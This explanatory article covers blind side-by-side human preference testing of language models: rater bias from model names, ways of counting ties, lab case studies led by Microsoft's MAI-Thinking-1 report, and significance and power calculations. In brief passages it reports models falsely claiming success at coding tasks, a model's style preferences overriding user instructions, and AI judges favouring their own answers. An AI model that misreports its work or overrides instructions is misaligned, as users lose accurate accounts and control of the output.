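# Blind human preference evaluation of language model versions in writing, coding, analysis and mathematics

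## What is a blind human preference evaluation?

A blind human preference evaluation compares language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People read two models' answers to the same request and say which they prefer, without knowing which model wrote which. Developers run these tests to find out whether a new release is better than their previous one or a competitor's. Public websites, the largest of which is Arena, use them to rank hundreds of models.

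In an invented example, someone types, "A recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for ten?" A computer sends this request, called the prompt, to two models and shows their answers side by side in random order, labeled A and B. Answer A is "750 grams." Answer B gives about 700 grams, adds that rinsing the rice makes it less sticky, and ends with a wish for a good evening. The person reading, called the rater, finds B friendlier and clicks on it. The names of the two models appear only after the rater has chosen.

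In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The comparison is blind because the models' names are hidden until the rater has voted. A vote for A or B is called a decisive vote. Raters who cannot choose may have other options. Arena offered "tie" and "both are bad", according to the site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Some raters are paid and others are volunteers. On public sites, they are also called voters.

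The evaluation compares versions, which are particular releases of a model. A fixed version, or snapshot, does not change after release. GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, are two versions from OpenAI. After the release of GPT-5 annoyed many users, an anonymous programmer built a website that showed visitors unlabelled answers from both and told them at the end which version they had preferred. The results that people posted on social media were split, according to VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o*, but people who post their results are not a random sample of those who voted. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, had evaluators compare the same two versions on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and they slightly preferred the older GPT-4o.

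One vote is weak evidence, so evaluators collect hundreds or thousands and calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. In *DSArena* (2026), a test on data science tasks, Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons, or 88.5%. Any ties count toward the total but not as wins. Careful evaluators also report a confidence interval, the range of true win rates that are plausible given the votes, usually at the 95% level.

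Two other kinds of test don't use human raters. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored by a program, by a model or against an answer key. The other kind uses an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers.

### Why compare instead of giving marks?

If raters give each answer a mark out of ten, the marks depend partly on how strict each rater is. Suppose a strict rater would give a good answer 6 and a weaker one 5, while a generous rater would give them 9 and 8. Both prefer the same answer, but if the strict rater sees only the good answer and the generous rater sees only the weaker one, the weaker answer scores higher, 8 to 6. In a side-by-side comparison, each rater's strictness affects both answers and cancels out. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading standard. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert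 Scale Ratings* (2020), which deals with conversations between people and chatbots, raises the same difficulty for a single rater, who has to keep to one standard from the first mark to the last.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) provides the clearest measurement, though for computer-generated gestures rather than text. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's reliability was 0.77 when they compared pairs and 0.62 when they gave ratings. They also finished each page about six seconds sooner with pairs. For text, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 experiment in which people took longer and agreed less when they scored outputs than when they ranked them. GPT-3.5 also did better with comparisons. In *QuRating* (2024), its judgements of writing style had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human judgements when it compared documents and 0.61 when it graded them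 one at a time.

However, a vote for A over B doesn't show whether A is good, which is why a "both are bad" button is useful. Results also depend on which other versions were in the test. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) chose direct scores for image generators partly because rankings from different dates are hard to compare.

A forced choice can also produce a preference when the answers barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two AI judges score pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When asked to choose, the same judges still picked winners, and on many of the closest questions they picked different ones when asked again. A tie option helps only if raters use it, and the AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) avoided ties even when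 the answers were of equal quality. People may well be more willing to declare a tie.

### Why the names stay hidden

A model's name can affect how people judge its answers, because its reputation creates expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this by lying to some participants about which model they were using. The 162 participants each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Each first read a description of the true model, a stronger one from the same family or a weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

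Before using the model, participants who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed, but the group with the flattering description still gave higher ratings, even though the design had given that group weaker models on average. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work without human votes. Those scores rose with the actual model's strength and showed no reliable link to the description.

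Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found something similar with invented products. Participants chose between an option with five stars for performance and an energy-saving option with three, unaware that GPT-4o mini powered both. Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, those who picked the three-star option reported lower satisfaction, with a median of 5.33 against 6.00. Because participants chose their own option, some of the gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

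Both studies collected ratings of a single system. The best evidence on how labels affect choices between texts comes from experiments that compare human and machine writing. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, gathered 16,200 judgements on rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters saw each pair of texts with no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions with 556 people, who chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4.

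Share of choices that went to the text a human really wrote:

| Task | Labels hidden | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Each row uses the same texts. In all four tasks, the human text did slightly worse than the machine text when readers didn't know the author, better when it was correctly labeled, and much worse when it was labeled as the machine's. *Label Effects* (2026), an eye-tracking study, offers a partial explanation. It found that people rely heavily on the source label when they judge whether to trust a text.

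Labels do not always change how people respond to text. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in ratings between short stories labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled, although the ratings varied enough to hide a modest effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust before the conversation, but the chatbot, which was GPT-4o in every case, changed people's minds about equally with either label.

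These experiments also don't settle how much people would favor one AI company's name over another's. The closest test, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), used AI judges and found that Claude picked its own text 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with true ones. Those figures can't be reliably applied to people, since AI judges reacted to labels 2.5 times as strongly as humans did in the experiment by Haverals and Martin. Hiding the names is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and a shift of even five points could reverse a close result.

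Morabito and colleagues suggest that the votes behind public leaderboards also partly measure expectations. Their experiment does not show this, because their participants saw a model's name from the start, while Arena's voters see names only after voting. They do point out that blinding fails whenever a rater can work out the model from the answer. Some answers name the model or its maker, and Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned either. Style is harder to filter. The eight AI judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) favoured their own medical answers even with every name hidden, so they must have been responding to something in the text. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. A person who uses one chatbot every day may also recognise its style.

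### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose 100 raters compare a new version with an old one. The new version wins 48 times and loses 40 times, and 12 raters call a tie. The new version's win rate depends on how the ties are counted.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Counted separately, as neither win nor loss | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% |
| Split, half a win to each side | (48 + 6) ÷ 100 | 54% |
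| Left out | 48 ÷ 88 | 54.5% |

All three figures are correct. The first looks like a defeat only if the reader takes 50% for the break-even line, and it is not one here: the old version's rate on the same rule is 40%, and the two do not add up to 100%. With ties split or left out, they do, and anything above 50% means more wins than losses. (Whether a lead of eight votes in 100 means anything is a matter of statistical significance.)

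Splitting ties and leaving them out gave nearly the same answer because there were few ties. If W is the number of wins, L the number of losses and N the total number of votes, splitting ties gives 50% plus (W − L) ÷ 2N, while leaving them out gives 50% plus (W − L) ÷ 2(W + L). When there are ties, the second formula divides the same lead by a smaller number, so it puts the leader further ahead. With 18 wins, 72 ties and 10 losses, the lead is again eight votes and splitting ties again gives 54%, but leaving them out gives 64.3%. Reporting only the 64% would hide the fact that nearly three in four raters saw no difference.

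The choice of whether to count ties can also make judges seem to disagree. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) used two AI judges to test a new way for companion chatbots to use their memory of a user, on 400 pairs of answers, and kept ties in the total. One judge preferred the new method in 36.5% of pairs and the old in 21.3%, and called the other 42.3% ties. The second preferred the new method in 50.8%, with 21.3% ties. When ties are left out, the 14-point gap between the judges shrinks to about one point, with win rates of 63.2% and 64.4% for the new method. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a tie.

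### Preferred, correct, useful

The rater in the rice example voted for the wrong answer. Ten people need 750 grams, as answer A said, and the friendlier answer B was 50 grams short. The vote still validly records the rater's preference, but checking whether an answer is correct takes a calculation, a source or an expert. Raters who do not check are poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were right. Correct answers averaged 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

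A third question is which model is more useful over time. The rater votes within minutes of reading, before the cook finds out at dinner whether there was enough rice. Over months of use, it also matters how often a model fails and how much checking its work needs, and a single comparison provides little evidence of either. Researchers can ask regular users instead, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) did in a survey about how satisfied people are with chat assistants and how they divide their time among them. But those users know which product they are using, and ChatGPT users' satisfaction in the survey varied with whether ChatGPT had been their first AI tool. Evidence about long-term use therefore tends to be influenced by the reputations and habits that a blind test excludes.

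## How do laboratories compare versions with hired raters?

Laboratories often test whether people prefer a new version by paying raters to compare it with another model. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, does not rely on Arena for this. *Command A* (2025) explains that a new model often needs several thousand public votes before its score is reliable, and that the public's prompts tend to be simple. In a commissioned test, the laboratory picks the prompts, opponents and raters, which makes the test faster and better targeted but also gives the laboratory many chances to favor its own model.

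Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, commissioned such a test for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it introduced in June 2026. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Raters from Surge AI compared MAI-Thinking-1 with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes most of the procedure.

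### Choosing the prompts

The test used 1,276 tasks, all in English. About 30% were conversations with several turns, and the rest were single requests. Experts wrote some prompts, following a list of real-world uses. The others came from logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Microsoft AI removed log entries that contained personal information, lacked context or tried to trick the model. It also removed every prompt that needed a coding environment, image generation or outside tools. It then sampled the remaining prompts to cover a range of uses and difficulty levels.

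| Kind of task | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Open questions; brainstorming and advice; writing | 13–14% each |
| Structured problem-solving; extracting information; academic help; generating insights; summarizing | 6–7% each |
| Planning; questions about a supplied text; analyzing a text in other ways | 5% each |
| Small talk; role-play; personal support; entertainment | 3–4% each |

Neither coding nor mathematics has its own category, although some of both may fall under structured problem-solving or academic help. Leaving out prompts that need a coding environment is practical, since a rater who reads two chat answers can't easily run a large program. But Microsoft promotes MAI-Thinking-1 mainly for coding and mathematics, so the preference result covers little of what the model is sold for.

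Cohere gave code much more room, with 300 of its roughly 800 prompts, mostly on analysis and debugging. Another 350 were general, and 150 covered reasoning and mathematics. Cohere's annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, because existing ones might have been in a rival model's training data. Cohere also wanted difficult prompts, and it measured difficulty by counting requirements. For example, a request for a summary of a certain length has two. An older Cohere model then filtered the collection, and *Command A* acknowledges that the filter may have been too strict in some cases. All the prompts were single requests, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

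Other languages need their own prompts. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's raters found translated prompts unnatural, so native speakers wrote new ones. Graders also checked whether answers sounded local. For example, they could flag an answer that used "soccer" instead of "football" for a British user.

### Running the models and hiding their names

The laboratory next sends every prompt to both models and saves the answers. The settings it uses can matter as much as the choice of model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model scored 7.7% on a very hard exam when it answered immediately and 37.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. A fair comparison therefore has to fix how long each model may reason, what standing instructions it receives and whether it can search the web.

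Microsoft AI reports reasoning-effort settings for its automated benchmarks, some of which it ran on Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, but not for the human test. If the Claude models ran at lower effort in the human test, the comparison was easier for MAI-Thinking-1. If they ran at full effort, their answers may have been longer, which could also have affected the votes.

The source of the answers also matters, because two companies can host the same downloadable model differently. Cohere got GPT answers directly from OpenAI, and answers from Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 through a hosting company, Together AI. Apple's phones run a compressed version of the model it trains. Compression can lower quality, so Apple used the compressed version in some of its comparisons.

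Software then removes the models' names and shuffles the answers, so that neither model benefits from always appearing first. Cohere randomized the order. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a study that compared AI judges with six human raters, gave each person a different order. Microsoft AI calls its test blind in its launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, but doesn't explain there or in the technical report how it hid the names or whether it shuffled the answers.

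### Screening raters and choosing a scale

The Surge raters were native English speakers, some with general backgrounds and others with professional ones. They qualified by passing several stages of screening in skills such as fact-checking, reading comprehension and judging whether an answer follows instructions. Their training materials included examples of common failures. Such screening probably produces raters who catch more errors than the public would, and so are less typical of it.

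Each rater first examined the two answers separately and marked each as having no issues, minor issues or major issues on five qualities: instruction following, factuality, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. Raters used a search engine to help check facts. They then compared the two answers on a seven-point scale from −1.5 ("much worse than") to 1.5 ("much better than"), with zero for no preference.

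The order of these steps affects what the vote measures. A rater who had to mark factuality first would have been more likely to notice that the friendly rice recipe was 50 grams short. The final preference therefore comes from a careful reader who has just checked both answers, and an ordinary user might choose differently.

Cohere's annotators followed a similar routine, in which they rated each answer from 1 to 5, could label common failures, and then chose among five options, from "Completion A is much better" to "Completion B is much better". To calculate win rates, Cohere ignored the difference between "slightly" and "much" and counted each tie as half a win. *Command A* reports that using the full scale did not change how the models ranked, but that the extra options made annotators more confident in their choices.

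A finer scale can still reveal something that a count of wins hides, and Microsoft's results include an example.

### How much do raters agree?

Laboratories measure agreement between raters by having several people judge the same pairs of answers. The simplest measure is how often two raters make the same choice. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tested models on professional work, experts compared unlabeled documents from their own occupation and averaged more than an hour per comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

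*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found almost the same figure for long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who flip coins agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

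(71.4 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.43

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.43 moderate agreement. In the same study, kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts, where taste matters more.

Ties lower agreement further. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* collected human verdicts on 120 pairs of answers and measured agreement at 0.47 on a related scale. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. The study excluded a sixth rater, who had agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. That rater may have been careless or may have had different taste, but excluding them raises the agreement figure either way.

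Microsoft AI reports "strong inter-annotator agreement" among its raters but gives no figure. Strong agreement would be surprising, given that experts with an hour for each comparison disagree almost three times in ten. Perhaps Microsoft counted two raters as agreeing when their scores were close, or measured agreement on the five qualities instead of the final choice. A test with low agreement can still be useful. If people's tastes differ, a divided vote is the correct result, but the laboratory needs more raters to measure the division accurately.

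### What Microsoft's raters preferred

MAI-Thinking-1 narrowly beat Sonnet 4.6 and lost to Opus 4.6. In the table, positive numbers favor MAI-Thinking-1.

| Result for MAI-Thinking-1 | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 49% | 43% |
| Tied | 6% | 5% |
| Lost | 45% | 52% |
| Average preference (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Instruction following (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.04 ± 0.02 |
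| Factuality (−1 to 1) | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Conciseness and relevance (−1 to 1) | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Completeness (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Style and tone (−1 to 1) | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |

Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 52% against Sonnet and 45.5% against Opus. The lead over Sonnet is small enough to need a test for statistical significance.

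MAI-Thinking-1's average preferences against Sonnet and Opus are equally far from zero, although it led Sonnet by four percentage points and trailed Opus by nine. The strength of the votes explains the difference. If every vote in the Sonnet comparison, for either side, had been as strong as the scale allows, a four-point lead would have produced an average of only 0.06 (0.04 × 1.5). The actual average was 0.07, and some votes were probably weaker than the maximum. Unless rounding has distorted the figures, raters who preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet must therefore have had stronger preferences, on average, than those who preferred Sonnet, which makes the win look larger in the average than in the vote count.

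MAI-Thinking-1's advantages were in concision and style. It had no advantage in factuality against either opponent, and it was slightly worse than Opus at following instructions. Across the five qualities combined, it was 0.03 ahead of Opus, yet raters preferred Opus overall. They must have given some qualities more weight than others, or cared about something outside the five.

Microsoft had trained the model for concision and style. Under the company's style guide, answers should have short introductions, few emojis and easily scanned text, and during training the model lost points for unusually long or short answers. Microsoft AI also trained it with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, built from the choices of paid annotators at several companies. AI judges graded its style as having no, minor or major issues, and the Surge raters later used the same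 three grades. Much of the style training material came from Copilot logs and vendor-written prompts, while the test used Copilot logs and expert-written prompts.

The test therefore measured qualities that Microsoft had worked on, with prompts similar to those used in training, though this does not mean that the model was trained on the test prompts themselves. The results are useful to Microsoft, which wants to know whether Copilot's users will like the model, but less informative for someone who uses a model for other work.

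### Staff, trainers and live users

DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers, rather than outside raters, whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. All of them used it for coding in their daily work. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, 52% said yes, 39% leaned toward yes and fewer than 9% said no. They knew they were judging their own company's model, so their approval is weak evidence. Their complaints are more informative. They mentioned trivial mistakes, misread vague prompts and overthinking, all of which a rater could miss in a single pair of answers.

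A laboratory can also use its trainers, the people who write and grade examples for its models, as OpenAI did when it tested o1-preview. Trainers can vote blind and have plenty of practice judging answers. However, if they have spent months applying the laboratory's guidelines, they may prefer a model trained to follow those guidelines.

A third option is to test a version with people who already use the product. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model. Users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). The main advantage of this method is that the prompts are real requests, not ones that somebody wrote or filtered for the test. Users also know best what they wanted from their own questions.

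xAI does not report how many votes it collected, how it counted ties or what people asked about. Without the number of votes, readers can't tell whether the result is precise to two decimal places. The users who voted may differ from those who ignored the question, and all of them had already chosen Grok. The builds were preliminary, so the result may not apply exactly to the model that xAI released. A company also can't easily use this method to compare its model with a competitor's, because it would have to serve the competitor's answers to its own customers.

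Anthropic reports that early users of Claude Code, its programming tool, preferred Sonnet 4.6 to the previous Sonnet about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5, a larger and older model, 59% of the time. They also said it made fewer false claims of success and was less frustrating in long sessions. Microsoft's test included Sonnet 4.6 but excluded the extended coding work that these observations describe. Anthropic does not report how many people took part or whether they knew which version they were using, so the preference may partly reflect the appeal of a new release.

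### What do the reports leave out?

Mistral AI, a French laboratory, described its test in a few sentences in *Mistral Small 3* (2025), and many other reports are about as brief. Raters from an outside company compared unlabeled answers to more than 1,000 coding and general prompts, but Mistral did not publish the prompts.

| Test | Number of prompts | Raters | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
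| Microsoft AI | 1,276 | Hired through Surge; number not reported | "Strong"; no figure |
| *Command A* | About 800 | About 65 per run | Not reported |
| Mistral AI | More than 1,000 | Hired through a vendor; number not reported | Not reported |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, office tasks | 30 | Number not reported | Not reported |
| *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* | Not reported | Number not reported | Not reported |
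| xAI | Not reported | Live users; number not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Not reported | Early users; number not reported | Not reported |

None of the seven gives the number of people who judged each prompt. That number matters because three votes on one prompt provide less information about a model than one vote on each of three prompts. The total number of raters matters too. If every prompt got one vote, Cohere's 65 annotators judged about 12 prompts each, so no single person's taste could influence the result much. If Microsoft had used only ten raters, each would have judged about 128 prompts and had more influence on the result.

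None of them published its full list of prompts either. There is a good reason for keeping prompts secret, since published ones can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from investigating a strange result. Mistral acknowledged that its human results sometimes "starkly differ" from public benchmarks and wrote that it had taken extra care to make the test fair, but readers cannot check this.

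The choice of prompts can favor a model even if every vote is honest. Cohere selected prompts with several requirements, such as a length limit, and then found that people particularly liked how well Command A followed instructions on format and style. Simple, open questions would have tested that ability less. DeepSeek tested Chinese writing because it is one of the main uses of its chatbot. Its model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1% on everyday writing tasks, partly because Gemini's stylistic preferences sometimes overrode the user's instructions. On the hardest writing prompts, however, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the DeepSeek model by 52.0% to 45.9%.

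The choice of opponent can affect the result even more. On the same set of reasoning prompts, Command A won 71.7% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 30.7% against GPT-4.5. *Command A* reports both figures, but a company could publish only the first without saying anything false. DeepSeek explains that it chose Gemini because it was the best outside model for Chinese writing in DeepSeek's own tests. Apple mostly compared its phone model with others of similar size, which makes sense given the limits of a phone. It acknowledges that its larger server model trailed GPT-4o.

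Microsoft published its model's loss to Opus 4.6 in the technical report but left it out of the launch announcement. When discussing human preferences in the announcement, Microsoft AI cites only the win over Sonnet 4.6, though it mentions that its model and Opus 4.6 scored about the same on a coding benchmark. Surge, which sells these evaluations, also mentions only the win in its own account and says laboratories use its evaluations "to prove" how their models compare with the best. Blinding keeps the sponsor's interests from influencing individual votes, but the sponsor still chooses which results to advertise.

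The way a company reports ties can also make its model look better. In a blind test on 30 Chinese office tasks, where the models had access to a command line and web search, DeepSeek's model had a "non-loss rate" of 63% against Opus 4.6, or 19 tasks if each counted once. A non-loss rate adds ties to wins, so it is always at least as high as the win rate. By the same measure, MAI-Thinking-1 would score 55% against Sonnet and 48% against Opus.

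Laboratories often use human tests during development as well as at the end. An earlier version of Cohere's Command A had a win rate of 30.0% against GPT-4o on code, compared with 46.8% for the final version. Microsoft used human evaluations when it adjusted the mix of training data. This is a sensible way to build a model that people like, but if a laboratory tests several candidates and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck, and a test with new prompts would tend to give a lower one. Neither company reports how many candidates it tested.

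## When is a lead between two versions too small to count?

MAI-Thinking-1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, with 6% ties. If Microsoft AI repeated the test with new prompts and raters, the percentages would shift, and Sonnet might come out ahead. An evaluator can calculate how often chance alone would produce a lead of that size, and how many votes a test needs to make chance an unlikely explanation.

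### Could chance explain the lead?

The calculation starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that people have no overall preference between the two versions. If it holds, the true win rate, which unlimited prompts and raters would produce, is 50%, and each decisive vote is like a fair coin flip.

Suppose a new version wins eight of ten decisive votes. Ten coin flips can land in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 56 have at least eight heads and another 56 have at least eight tails. A coin therefore produces a result at least this lopsided 11% of the time, and this probability is the p-value. It counts both directions because nobody knew before the test which version would lead. For nine wins out of ten, the p-value is 2%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so nine wins would be significant but eight would not.

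A p-value of 0.11 means that equally popular versions would produce a result at least this extreme 11% of the time, not that there is an 11% chance the versions are equally popular.

This procedure is called the sign test. *WavAlign* (2026), which compared spoken dialogue models, used it in its usual form, leaving out ties and comparing wins with losses. For more than a few dozen votes there is a shortcut, where W is the number of wins and L the number of losses:

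z = (W − L) ÷ √(W + L)

The top of the fraction is the lead, and the bottom is the typical size of a lead that coin flips produce. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

The invented test with 48 wins, 40 losses and 12 ties has a p-value of 0.46, so its eight-vote lead is very weak evidence that one version is better. With 18 wins, 10 losses and 72 ties, the same lead has a p-value of 0.18, which is lower but still not significant. Chance produces an eight-vote lead less often among 28 decided votes than among 88.

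### The range of plausible win rates

The p-value addresses only whether a true win rate of 50% is plausible. A confidence interval gives the whole plausible range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard method for test scores, and it works for votes too. If a model wins a share p of n decisive votes, the standard error, which measures how much that share would typically vary from one test to the next, is

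√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A model that wins 60 of 100 votes has an interval from 50.4% to 69.6%. With 240 wins in 400 votes the interval narrows to 55.2% to 64.8%, so four times as many votes halve its width. If many evaluators ran tests and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simple formula fails for small, one-sided results. A model that wins all 16 of its votes would get an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 16 votes had removed all doubt. *SFT-TA* (2025), which tested AI systems that find themes in text, used a better formula, the Wilson interval:

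(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 16 wins out of 16, it gives 81% to 100%. With a thousand votes and a close result, the two formulas give almost the same range.

### Microsoft's results, tested

Microsoft AI published percentages rather than counts, but if each of the 1,276 tasks received one rating, MAI-Thinking-1 won about 625 comparisons with Sonnet and lost about 574, which gives it 52.1% of the decisive votes. Its lead was about 51 votes, while 1,199 coin flips typically produce a lead of about 35. This gives a z of about 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.14, so if the two models were equally popular, about one test in seven would show a lead at least this large for one of them. Even if rounding hid a larger lead, with true percentages of 49.5% and 44.5%, the p-value would be 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

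The loss to Claude Opus 4.6 is much clearer.

| | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses (approximate) | 625 and 574 | 549 and 664 |
| Win rate, ties left out | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 49.3% to 55.0% | 42.5% to 48.1% |
| z | 1.5 | −3.3 |
| p-value, sign test | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Average preference (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| p-value, average preference | 0.02 | 0.02 |

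The last row depends on what "± 0.06" means, which Microsoft AI does not explain alongside the results. It is most likely half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. It cannot be one standard error, because 0.06 would be too large. Scores run from −1.5 to 1.5, so their standard deviation is at most 1.5, reached only if half the raters chose each extreme. With 1,276 ratings, the standard error is therefore at most 1.5 ÷ √1,276, or 0.042.

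On that reading, the 95% interval for the average preference over Sonnet runs from 0.01 to 0.13. It excludes zero, so the win is significant by this measure, though not by the vote count. If Microsoft AI used a 90% interval instead, the 95% interval would be about ±0.07 and the win would be borderline.

The two measures disagree because the sign test counts every win equally, while the average gives a vote of 1.5 three times the weight of a vote of 0.5. Votes for MAI-Thinking-1 seem to have been slightly stronger. If the average vote for Sonnet had a strength of 1.00, the published figures imply a strength of 1.06 for the average vote for MAI-Thinking-1, and that small difference was enough to make the win over Sonnet significant. The same calculation for the Opus comparison gives 1.05.

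The vote count estimates how often people will prefer a model, and the average also reflects how much they prefer it, provided that "much better" is worth three times as much as the mildest preference. An evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing any votes, because calculating both and reporting the more flattering one makes a chance win more likely. Here, the evidence that raters preferred Opus is strong by either measure, and the evidence that they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet is weak.

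### How many votes are enough?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and evaluators often aim for 80%. The number of votes this takes follows from the standard error. Call the distance between the true win rate and 50% δ, so that δ is 0.10 for a true rate of 60%. In a close contest the standard error is about 0.5 ÷ √n. To be significant, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. If the true rate were exactly at that threshold, chance would push half of all tests below it. For 80% of tests to clear the threshold, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

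δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 ÷ √n, which gives n = (1.4 ÷ δ)²

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the matching shortcut for 90% power, n = 2.63 ÷ δ².

| True win rate | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 66 |
| 60% | 194 | 263 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

The 80% column includes a small correction for lopsided contests, so it shows 194 rather than 196 for a true rate of 60%. Halving the difference between the versions quadruples the number of votes needed. If a fifth of the votes are ties, the test needs a quarter more comparisons.

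With about 1,200 decisive votes, Microsoft AI's test could reliably detect a true win rate of 54% or more. If the true rate against Sonnet is 52.1%, a test of that size would give a significant result only about 31% of the time. Detecting a lead that small with 80% power would take about 4,300 decisive votes.

Many tests are so small that they can detect only large leads. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small Chinese model's writing sound less artificial and ran two rounds of blind human comparisons, with 24 and 16 pairs of texts. Qian calculated that tests of this size can detect only preferences of 85% or more, and warned that they can miss real preferences. The 85% figure is about right for 16 votes, since a version needs 13 wins for significance and one with a true win rate of 85% would get them 79% of the time. Qian's recommendation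 of 300 pairs to detect a true win rate of 60% is somewhat cautious, because 300 decisive votes would detect it about 94% of the time.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. If a version needs at least 13 wins out of 16 to pass, one that people actually prefer 60% of the time can pass only by luck, and its published win rate will then be at least 81%.

A test can show a significant lead at an observed win rate well below the true win rate it can reliably detect. *SFT-TA* estimated that 100 comparisons could reliably detect a true win rate of 70%, and then declared an improvement only if the observed rate was above 70%. But in a one-sided test like the one it used, 59 wins out of 100 are significant before any correction for multiple tests. A system with a true win rate of 70% would miss the stricter cutoff about half the time, even though the calculation was meant to ensure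 that the test would reliably detect it.

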